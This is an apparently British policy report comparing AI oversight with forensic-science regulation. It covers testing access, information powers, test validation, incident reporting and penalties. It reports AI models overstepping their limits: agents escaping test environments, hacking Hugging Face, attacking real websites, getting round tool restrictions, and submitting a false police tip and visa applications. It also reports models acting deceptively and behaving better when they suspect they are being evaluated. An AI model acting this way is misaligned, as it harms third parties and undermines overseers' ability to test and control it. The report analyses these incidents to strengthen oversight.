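| October 2026 | Latest models | AISI's access resumed |

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model for which AISI was left out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic did not explain its decision. The omission was serious given the Mythos models' capabilities. In April, AISI had found that the Mythos preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

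In the second September case, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official said "they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is a reasonable concern with models that are good at finding security flaws. But the companies had put the models on sale on 22 September, so waiting for the Americans probably prevented AISI from testing them before release.

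The administration reversed its request about two weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the reversal. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but when an interviewer asked whether the deal would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

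The table can't give a rate of compliance because journalists are more likely to report a refusal than a routine test, and there is no full list of releases to compare the table with. Pugh had the same difficulty before he surveyed forensic providers. The cases show that AISI usually got some access from the leading American companies, and that the developer and the American government decided how much it got and when.

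Promises to share information also have limits. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, internal data and documents so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic removed confidential material from the published report. When the business committee asked for the full version, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material could help competitors. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

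Anthropic did more than the law required by giving METR any access. Trade secrets are a fair reason not to publish, but a weaker reason to refuse a confidential copy. Under the 2021 Act, a forensic provider under investigation cannot cite a duty of confidence to withhold information from the Regulator.

### When companies stop themselves

Developers have also held back models without being ordered to. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Reuters, said the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

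In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. In November the Conservative MP David Reed asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. White's letter mentions another Amodei essay, which sets out five principles for legislation, and says Anthropic has begun taking voluntary steps towards them.

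These are real sacrifices for competing developers, and they are evidence against the view that developers will release anything they can sell. In the inquiry into speed estimates, some police forces also stopped without an order, but the companies, which had income to lose, carried on. An AI developer has income to lose too, which makes OpenAI's decision more impressive but also harder to rely on.

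OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as a failure. If it had released the model anyway, AISI could only have published its concerns, assuming it had seen the model. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. A developer that delays a release may lose customers to one that doesn't, as accredited digital forensics firms lost contracts to cheaper rivals.

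In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a pre-release test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a House of Commons letter (2026) dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after this incident.

### The case for voluntary access

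Narayan made the best case for the voluntary system in July. He said no country, or certainly none outside the United States, had pre-release access because of a statute. Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It had gained this access through what he called state capacity, meaning testers good enough that companies wanted to work with them. Anyone proposing a different mechanism therefore had to show it would produce more access.

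Technical skill seems to have mattered. The responsible department had one AI researcher when AISI's first chair arrived in June 2023, according to the AI Security Institute. Within a year it had more than 30 technical researchers. People with those skills can earn far more at an AI company, and the chance to study unreleased models probably attracts them more than a job checking paperwork would. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

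Testers can examine a model more deeply when the company trusts them. A company will show testers its unfinished safeguards if it expects help, but it may let its lawyers decide what to send if it expects an enforcement order. For example, according to OpenAI's 2025 account, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report, and nobody had to prove a breach or wait for an appeal first.

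Cooperative testing can also keep up with the technology. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can write a new test as soon as a model shows a new ability, whereas version 2 of the forensic Code took about 20 months from first consultation to taking effect. In May 2026 AISI added a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and it didn't need a vote in Parliament to do so.

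The companies' location also limits what British law can do. Narayan said that none of them was incorporated or trained its models in Britain. This somewhat overstates the case for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. A developer that disliked a British legal duty could launch later in Britain or not at all. British law would have even less effect on capable Chinese models with published weights, which anyone can download. Narayan concluded that Britain had to prepare for dangerous models as well as test them.

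### What critics reply

Two months after Narayan's evidence, AISI lost access to several models. Its testers were as good as before, so technical skill had not been enough to secure access, and it took diplomacy to regain it. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, however, thought that Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious".

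McBride's point is also a problem for Newton-Rex's proposal. If the American government forbids a company to share a model, a British law can punish the company or keep the model off the British market, but it cannot get the model tested. In September, however, the American government only made a request. A company with a legal duty to AISI would have had a reason to refuse, or at least to ask that both governments test at the same time, so a statute would probably have helped in that case, though less than its supporters suggest.

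The Regulator has not had to choose between mechanisms, although Narayan spoke of switching from one to another. Bailey still works mostly through guidance, expert groups and letters. Providers reported more of their own mistakes after the Code took effect. This is only weak evidence that legal powers need not destroy trust, because by July 2025 the Regulator had not used the strongest of those powers.

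A legal demand can make cooperation easier, as it did for the forensic providers that needed legal authority to give Pugh sensitive files. It may do the same for an AI developer that has promised confidentiality to customers or partners, though this is an inference from the forensic cases. A legal demand would not help where the obstacle is American law.

Critics could also worry that testers who depend on companies' goodwill will soften what they publish. The record so far is mildly reassuring. In August 2026 AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra to test soon afterwards. Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model within weeks, but UK officials saw that as aligning with Washington, and there is no evidence that it was retaliation. Before publishing a harsh result, AISI would still have to consider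 that the company it criticises can refuse the next test.

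## Finding out what AI developers do: registers, information powers and test standards

Gary Pugh took office without a list of the organisations he was supposed to regulate, and later found that his first survey had missed some police units doing digital work. An AI authority would start with a better list, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and most of them announce it when they do. But it would know far less about the models those companies keep for their own use.

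In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one of them was an internal research model. An authority could not have learned of this model from a register of company names. The register would need to list models too, though this is an inference from the forensic surveys and the Anthropic case.

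### Who must notify, and when

The Code regulates by type of work, so a sole trader who analyses DNA is covered as fully as a large laboratory. AI laws have mostly regulated by size instead, measured by computing power or money.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses both computing and revenue thresholds. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's legislature first based the threshold in its RAISE Act mainly on the cost of computing, at $100 million. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's thresholds, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk starting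 at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, well over the European threshold but just under the Californian one. If the developer then used another 2 × 10^25 operations for further training, the model would cross California's threshold of 10^26, which counts later training as well. Usually only the developer knows these numbers, so an authority would need a way to check them, perhaps against the records of the company that rented out the computers.

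Computing power is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and so notify the authority before anybody uses the model. But it is a crude guide to danger, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing.

Capability is closer to what people worry about, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether the developer should have notified anyone, and without a right of access, that testing is left to the developer. Revenue is easy to check and spares small firms, but a well-funded laboratory could train a very dangerous model before it has any revenue.

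It would make sense to use computing power to decide which developers must notify, and then test results to decide which to watch closely. The notification threshold could be low, since filling in a form takes a developer little effort. The cost of forensic accreditation falls hardest on sole practitioners, and an AI law could avoid this problem by reserving expensive duties for developers above a higher threshold. Ministers should be able to change the thresholds without a new Act, because the computing power needed for a given ability tends to fall.

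The timing of notification matters as much as the threshold. A requirement to notify at release would not have covered Anthropic's research model. A developer could instead notify the authority when it starts a large training run and again before its staff begin to use the model.

### What a demand for information could cover

The Regulator can demand information only from a provider it already has reason to suspect. The same limit would work badly for an AI authority, because nearly all the evidence of risk is held by the AI developers themselves. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended ways to close the gaps it had found in access to models, verification of safety claims and controls on internal use. It also wanted containment that the government could enforce.

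To be useful, a demand for information would need to cover the model itself, including a version without its safeguards. It would also need to cover the company's test results, published or not, and records of how staff use models that the company has not released. California already collects a little information about internal use, since large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from it.

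Logs may be the most valuable records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did in a test, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling records to share with METR, an outside organisation that had requested them by agreement.

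Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which the company's own model, Claude, reviewed. The review found no other cases as severe as the first four. At one minute per transcript, a person would need roughly 90 working years to read them all, so an authority would also have to use AI for most of the reading. It should probably not rely on the model under investigation. It could also plant transcripts with known violations and count how many the search finds, much as Key Forensic Services sent spiked blood samples to Synlab.

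Developers can already agree to have their claims verified. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) sets out the company's case that its deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review and an independent one by METR alongside it. This is a good pattern for a statutory duty, because the developer has to make a definite claim and someone else sees the evidence. But because the exercise is voluntary, the developer chooses the reviewer and what the reviewer sees.

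The obvious objection is the need to protect trade secrets, which Anthropic has already raised with MPs. An AI law could, like the 2021 Act, override confidentiality without requiring publication. But theft is a greater risk for AI developers, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model, whereas a thief would have little use for a toxicology laboratory's validation file. An authority would therefore be wise not to hold weights. Its staff could test the model on the developer's machines, then compare a digital fingerprint of the tested file with that of the model in service to check that they match.

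The authority's powers would be harder to use on companies based abroad, as Pugh found with laboratories outside England and Wales. Britain could send a demand for information to a company's British subsidiary, or make answering a condition of selling in Britain. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) acknowledge that the UK lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A British demand would probably work best on companies with many British customers or a large London office.

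A power to demand information would hardly affect a Chinese developer that publishes its weights and has no British business to lose. An authority can download and test such a model without asking, which it cannot do with a closed one, but it still wouldn't see the training records or the developer's own tests. An international agreement might help it get those. The business committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

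### How to validate a test of an AI model

A laboratory can check its speed estimates against a car travelling at a known speed, but nobody has an equally good reference for whether a model can help to build a biological weapon or escape human control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising an American proposal for binding rules, pointed out that these risks lack agreed evaluation methods and that the proposal left CAISI to develop them later, together with the firms being measured. According to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), people still disagree even about what the risks are and how likely they are.

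Testers could make their own reference samples by training models to have a particular ability and conceal it, then check whether the evaluation finds it. If the evaluation finds the ability in 18 of 20 such models, its measured success rate is 90%, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. An ability that testers plant may also be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, so even a good result would be only a rough guide. It would still be much better than having no measurement of error, as was the case for many forensic methods before validation.

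Chance is another source of error, because a model can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security challenge in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. If each run independently carries that same 21% chance, a tester who did only five runs would have a 31% chance of missing the behaviour. Thirteen runs would bring this below 5%. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs, the tester would need about 300 runs to achieve the same.

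For the test, AISI deliberately gave the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that protect the released version. The figure of nine in 43 therefore applies to the unprotected model in that setting and cannot be taken as the rate for customers.

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that forensic validation does not face. Laboratory staff may take more care with a proficiency sample, but the sample itself does not change. Upstox, an Indian brokerage's news site, reported Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or under evaluation, and generally complied more closely with safety expectations when it suspected scrutiny. Anthropic called the effect moderate and argued that its tests still revealed important problems, because it had improved them and also used real behaviour in pilot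 deployments and tools that examine a model's internal workings.

That answer is reasonable, but all three checks are the developer's own, so an outside tester would need access to the same evidence before accepting it. Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. In some of the 2026 incidents, developers had told models they were in a simulation, and the models kept acting on that assumption after reaching the real internet. A test standard would have to specify what testers tell a model about its surroundings. Ideally, it would also require some runs that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

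Even a well-validated test would not stay useful for long. According to *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), AISI published results in May 2026 showing that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were substantially ahead of that trend. At that rate, the tasks become about five times longer in a year and 16 times longer in 20 months, which is how long the Regulator took to revise the Code. A test that was demanding when officials drafted a standard could be trivial by the time the standard took effect. Drug-driving tests don't have this problem, because the amount of cocaine that a driver can have in the blood doesn't keep growing in this way.

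### What an accredited tester could certify

Several proposals for AI regulation rely on independent testers. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group, recommended audits by government or government-accredited bodies. The same year Alan Davidson, who ran an American government agency that advises on technology policy, called for a workforce of independent AI auditors. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported his warning that a working audit system could take years to build. The business committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

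An accreditation body could already assess with confidence whether a tester keeps complete records, employs people who know the subject, has no stake in the result and runs models in a secure environment. Security was the weak point in Anthropic's four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that all four arose in evaluations built by the same outside partner, whose test environment should have had no connection to the internet but did. In these incidents Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

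AISI also had an incident, which involved internet access that it had deliberately switched on. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practice, combined with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented all of that summer's incidents. If he is right, assessors could hold testers to a security standard without waiting for better AI science. AISI should have to meet that standard too. The exemption that protects Crown bodies from the Regulator's orders would make even less sense for a public laboratory that handles the most dangerous models.

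An accredited tester could also certify a result, as long as the certificate was narrow. It might record how often a named version of a model gave dangerous help when the tester ran it 300 times on a given date, using a particular set of biological questions and with certain safeguards switched on. It should also list what the tester had no time to try. Such a certificate would not show that the model was safe, and it would lapse when the developer changed the model or the safeguards.

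Commercial pressure would work against this detail. A hospital choosing an AI system is unlikely to read a technical schedule and may check only whether the product has a certificate. The developer then has a reason to pick the quickest and least demanding tester, and the tester has a reason to keep a customer who will need another certificate within months. The developer may still display the certificate on its sales page after updating the system twice. Buyers could then rely on it as the police relied on Synlab's accreditation, although the tests were done on an earlier version.

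This limit has already appeared in security certification. Narayan said that the organisations AI agents got into during the summer's incidents had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions.

An authority could reduce the pressure on testers by assigning them to developers instead of letting developers choose, and by publishing every certificate with its expiry date. It could also secretly plant abilities in some of the models it sends to testers, to check whether they find them. UKAS's assessors do not normally run this kind of blind check with blood samples. Testers would still depend on fees, but careless ones would face a real chance of being caught.

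### Detailed rules or broad principles

Ritchie and colleagues propose a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. Until then, Britain had mostly let existing regulators oversee the use of AI in fields such as banking and medicine, and had left its development alone. Under a principles-based system, the law sets broad duties, such as keeping a model contained during tests, and developers must show how they have met them. The regulator can revise what it considers adequate without a change in the law.

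The forensic record partly supports this approach. The Code applied laboratory rules to crime scenes, and the Regulator had to suspend the accreditation requirement and redesign it. A detailed rulebook for AI evaluations would probably go out of date faster than the Code. The business committee also thinks regulation will have to become more flexible, and suggests that Britain may need a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

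Forensic laboratories once worked under something close to principles without detail, with each setting its own standard of accuracy. AI developers now do much the same when they decide what counts as an acceptable result in their own safety tests. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar criticism of the American proposal, which did not define "severe risk" although several duties depended on it. A developer accused of breaking a vague duty can always argue that it understood the duty differently.

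The two approaches can be combined. Parliament could set the principles and the kinds of harm that matter, while the authority published test methods and thresholds as guidance and revised them every few months. A developer that departed from the guidance would have to justify its alternative with evidence. The Code already works a little like this where it lets providers use methods outside their accreditation if they validate them.

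### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

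The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the department reminded technology companies that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

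Anthropic made the case public two days later, among several others. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

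Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. The company notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that one test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, 19 in August and one in May. The department processed none of them.

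Under the Code, a laboratory would have to report a comparable lapse to the Regulator. Anthropic's disclosure resembles such a self-referral, except that the company chose what to report, to whom and in how much detail.

### What a reporting duty would need

California's law gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's amended Act allows 72 hours. California's definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Philadelphia tip and the visa applications would almost certainly fall outside it. Choosing a definition is difficult in other fields too. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents counted as critical.

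A lower reporting threshold would bring in many trivial reports, but also more near misses, which are useful because they show a weakness before it does serious harm. An authority could ask for reports of serious incidents within days and a regular summary of the rest, with enough detail to show whether the same fault recurs. The Regulator's backlog suggests that an authority should not ask for more reports than its staff can read.

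A deadline that starts at discovery also gives developers no reason to discover incidents quickly. Anthropic hasn't published the date on which it noticed the Philadelphia tip, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 81 days went on detection and how much on reporting. For the January incident that Anthropic's first search missed, detection alone took about seven months. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, and the report should give the dates of both the event and its discovery. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

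In forensic work, an outsider sometimes finds the fault first. A defence expert spotted the problem at Synlab, and a person affected by an error usually knows that a test took place. Philadelphia police, however, did not know that an AI model had written to them, and might never have found out. An AI authority would therefore depend more on developers' reports than the Regulator does on laboratories' reports. Whistleblower protection also matters, because an employee may be the only other person who knows about an incident.

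The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure within a day by declaring that companies have a national security obligation to report and correct incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the task force's statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting. One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

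Gillian Tully also sent firm letters that had no legal force. The White House has much more leverage than she had, as its use of export controls showed, so companies may well comply. But without a published definition, they cannot be sure what they have to report.

Britain has no general reporting duty of this kind. In her September letter, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. Narayan's statement to Parliament three days later listed spending and guidance, including a share of £115 million for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but no duty to report. The business committee wants incident reporting to be mandatory.

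A voluntary system also puts the most open companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic published its cases and drew criticism from the police and a warning from the White House. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. A developer that looked less carefully, or kept quiet, would have had less bad press that autumn. Laboratories that report their own mistakes to the Regulator face a milder version of this problem. An authority that received reports from every developer could at least ask why one of them never reported a problem.

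## Acting on what is found: orders, courts, penalties and funding

British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block those that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Parliament could copy the Regulator's power to stop unsafe work into an AI law, but the 2021 Act was written for laboratories already doing casework, whose mistakes a court can often correct later.

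### Grounds for halting a release

The Regulator can issue an order when he believes that a laboratory is creating a substantial risk, which the Code interprets as any risk that is more than theoretical or remote. This low threshold does limited harm in forensic work. Wrongly banning a laboratory's speed estimates, for example, would delay some trials and reduce the company's income. If the Regulator acts too late, the police can still withdraw results, as they did with all 1,778 of Synlab's positive tests, and courts can overturn convictions.

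The test fits frontier models badly. Any model that is good at finding security flaws poses a more than theoretical risk of helping a criminal, so an authority could halt almost every major release. If Parliament instead required proof that serious harm was likely, the authority could rarely provide it before anyone had used the model. A developer could also argue that it is not creating a risk to the public while the model stays on its own computers, so an AI law would have to cover the risk that a release would create.

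The grounds for an order should also depend on whether anyone can reverse the release. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause £10 million of damage a week. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it after four weeks, the expected damage is 5% of £40 million, or £2 million. If it publishes the weights and the damage continues for two years, the expected damage is about £52 million. If a month of testing could settle whether the flaw exists, a month's delay that costs the developer £5 million would be well worth it before publishing the weights, but not before releasing the model on its own servers.

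Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk from published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. An authority could perhaps order cloud companies to stop hosting a published model, but it could not delete copies on private machines.

American law may also make it hard to act before a model's weights are published. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only limited ways to regulate open-weight models. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. The First Amendment doesn't bind the British Parliament, but a British ban would achieve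 little if the developer could still publish the weights in America.

An authority would have an easier task if it could act on any breach of a rule. It could quickly check whether a developer gave testers the final model 30 days before release, whereas showing a substantial risk may take weeks of testing. The main objection from the forensic record is that a breach may be harmless or unavoidable. An automatic ban for any breach would have stopped all 48 organisations that estimated vehicle speeds, even though none of them had a practical way to get accredited.

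AI rules could create the same problem if they required tests that nobody had yet developed. Rules about conduct avoid this problem because any developer can give notice, hand over a model and leave it unchanged while others test it. Breaking such a rule could justify a short pause until the developer complied. A rule based on what a model can do, such as a ban on any model that completes a certain simulated cyberattack, would need constant revision.

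The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, prefers approval before release for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It would also ban the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). An approval system puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't release a model if the tests are inconclusive, whereas a forensic laboratory can keep operating until the Regulator has grounds to stop it.

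UKAS accreditation is the nearest thing to prior approval in forensic science, and it did not prevent Synlab's failure.

A fairly small staff could review frontier models. If five developers each release six models a year, and each review takes four people four weeks, the reviews need 480 person-weeks a year, or about 11 full-time testers. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers within a year of its creation. An office that also had to approve AI systems used in hiring or policing would need many more people, and could soon have a backlog like the Regulator's.

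The forensic record seems to favour different legal tests for different kinds of release. The law could require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model. If a model stays on the developer's servers, the authority could pause it briefly when the developer breaks a conduct rule, but would need evidence of risk to ban it for longer. This is this report's judgement, not a proposal from the sources.

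### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

The American government stopped two models in June 2026 without a published code. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company disabled both. Fable 5 is for the general public, and Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. A company source quoted in Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) believed the government was worried about a technique for getting round Fable's safeguards. The source said the vulnerabilities found with the technique had already been known and patched.

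On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. Four days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls on both models in a letter to the company. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also added a safeguard against the technique. Access resumed on 1 July.

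The American government acted within days, far faster than the Regulator ever has. Pugh had not issued an order over speed estimates 21 months after he learned of the failed proficiency tests. If the danger was real, acting so quickly may have prevented serious harm.

But a forensic laboratory would have faced much less uncertainty. A compliance notice comes with reasons and a right of appeal, and it ends once the laboratory has taken the listed steps. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change", so Anthropic could lose its models again even if it kept every commitment.

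Other developers had no published rule to check their own models against. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and critics called the choice of trusted companies unfair and opaque. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published four days before the order against Anthropic, Heath (2026) criticised President Trump's executive order on AI for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that in October it was still unclear which models the resulting framework covered.

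Isaac Harris, who runs the non-profit Frontier Security Institute, was more favourable, telling Reuters that lifting the controls indicated there was now a process for setting standards for American models. The government also had a good reason not to publish the technique, since attackers could have used it. It could still have published the standard a model had to meet and let a judge examine the technique in private. Without those steps, outsiders can't tell whether the government stopped a dangerous model or overreacted to flaws that others had already fixed.

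### Substitutes for the courtroom

Forensic scientists know that a lawyer may ask a judge to exclude their evidence. Such challenges are rare and none succeeded in the Code's first year, so the threat is weaker than it sounds. AI developers don't face even this threat, because they can sell a model without having to defend its reliability before a judge. Liability, public procurement and insurance could each put some of the same pressure on them.

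Liability is the closest substitute, because a claim for damages can put the developer's safety evidence before a judge and an opposing expert. The main obstacle is that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). A small recruitment firm might have to pay for a fault that only the developer could have found. The job applicant may not know that AI was involved.

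The committee wants responsibility for harm to fall on those best able to prevent it. Parliament could limit the use of contracts to shift liability. It could also let courts treat a breach of an AI code as evidence, as they can with a breach of the forensic Code.

Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing £100 billion of damage, the expected damage is £100 million, so precautions costing £50 million are worth taking. But if the developer has only £10 billion to lose, its own expected loss is £10 million, so it would save money by skipping the precautions.

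Procurement has a better record in forensic science. Large commercial laboratories met the standards for years without a law, because most police contracts in the core disciplines required it. The British government could similarly refuse to buy from developers that don't give AISI early access. But departments might waive the condition for a model they wanted, much as the police extended their largest digital contract with a provider that fell short of the standards.

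Governments can also use their buying power to weaken a developer's safeguards. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Reuters reported. The designation barred military contractors from using Anthropic's AI in their work for the armed forces. An American appeals court upheld it in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A British procurement rule would be harder to abuse if it were public and covered only safety testing.

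Insurers could demand test results before covering a developer or its customers, and charge more for risky models. This works best when losses are frequent and independent. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% annual chance of losing £1 million, would pay about £10 million in a typical year. If the customers all use one model and a single flaw would hit them all, the average is still £10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £1 billion in a bad one. It would probably limit its cover or exclude such losses. Insurance may therefore help with everyday errors, but it is unlikely to restrain a developer whose model could cause a catastrophe.

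### Penalties, appeals and foreign developers

The 2021 Act does not provide for fines, and Bailey would like penalties that increase with the size of the organisation. Turnover is an imperfect measure of size for AI companies, because a laboratory funded by investors may have very little. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this for developers of general-purpose models by allowing fines of up to €15 million even where 3% of turnover would be less.

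Even a large fine may not deter a rushed release. For a developer with a turnover of £10 billion, a 3% fine is £300 million. If beating a rival to market is worth £500 million, the developer still gains by breaking the rule and paying the fine. Fines are better suited to late reports and withheld documents, where an authority can fine the developer for each day of delay. To stop a dangerous release, the authority needs an order that a court will enforce quickly.

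Appeals would have to move faster than they do under the forensic system, where a provider has 28 days just to lodge one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and released its successor in November. A three-month appeal could outlast the model's commercial life, so a developer that won might gain nothing. A tribunal whose members understand model testing could hear the case within a week. The order could stay in force until the hearing, as a compliance notice normally does, but lapse if the authority wasn't ready to defend it.

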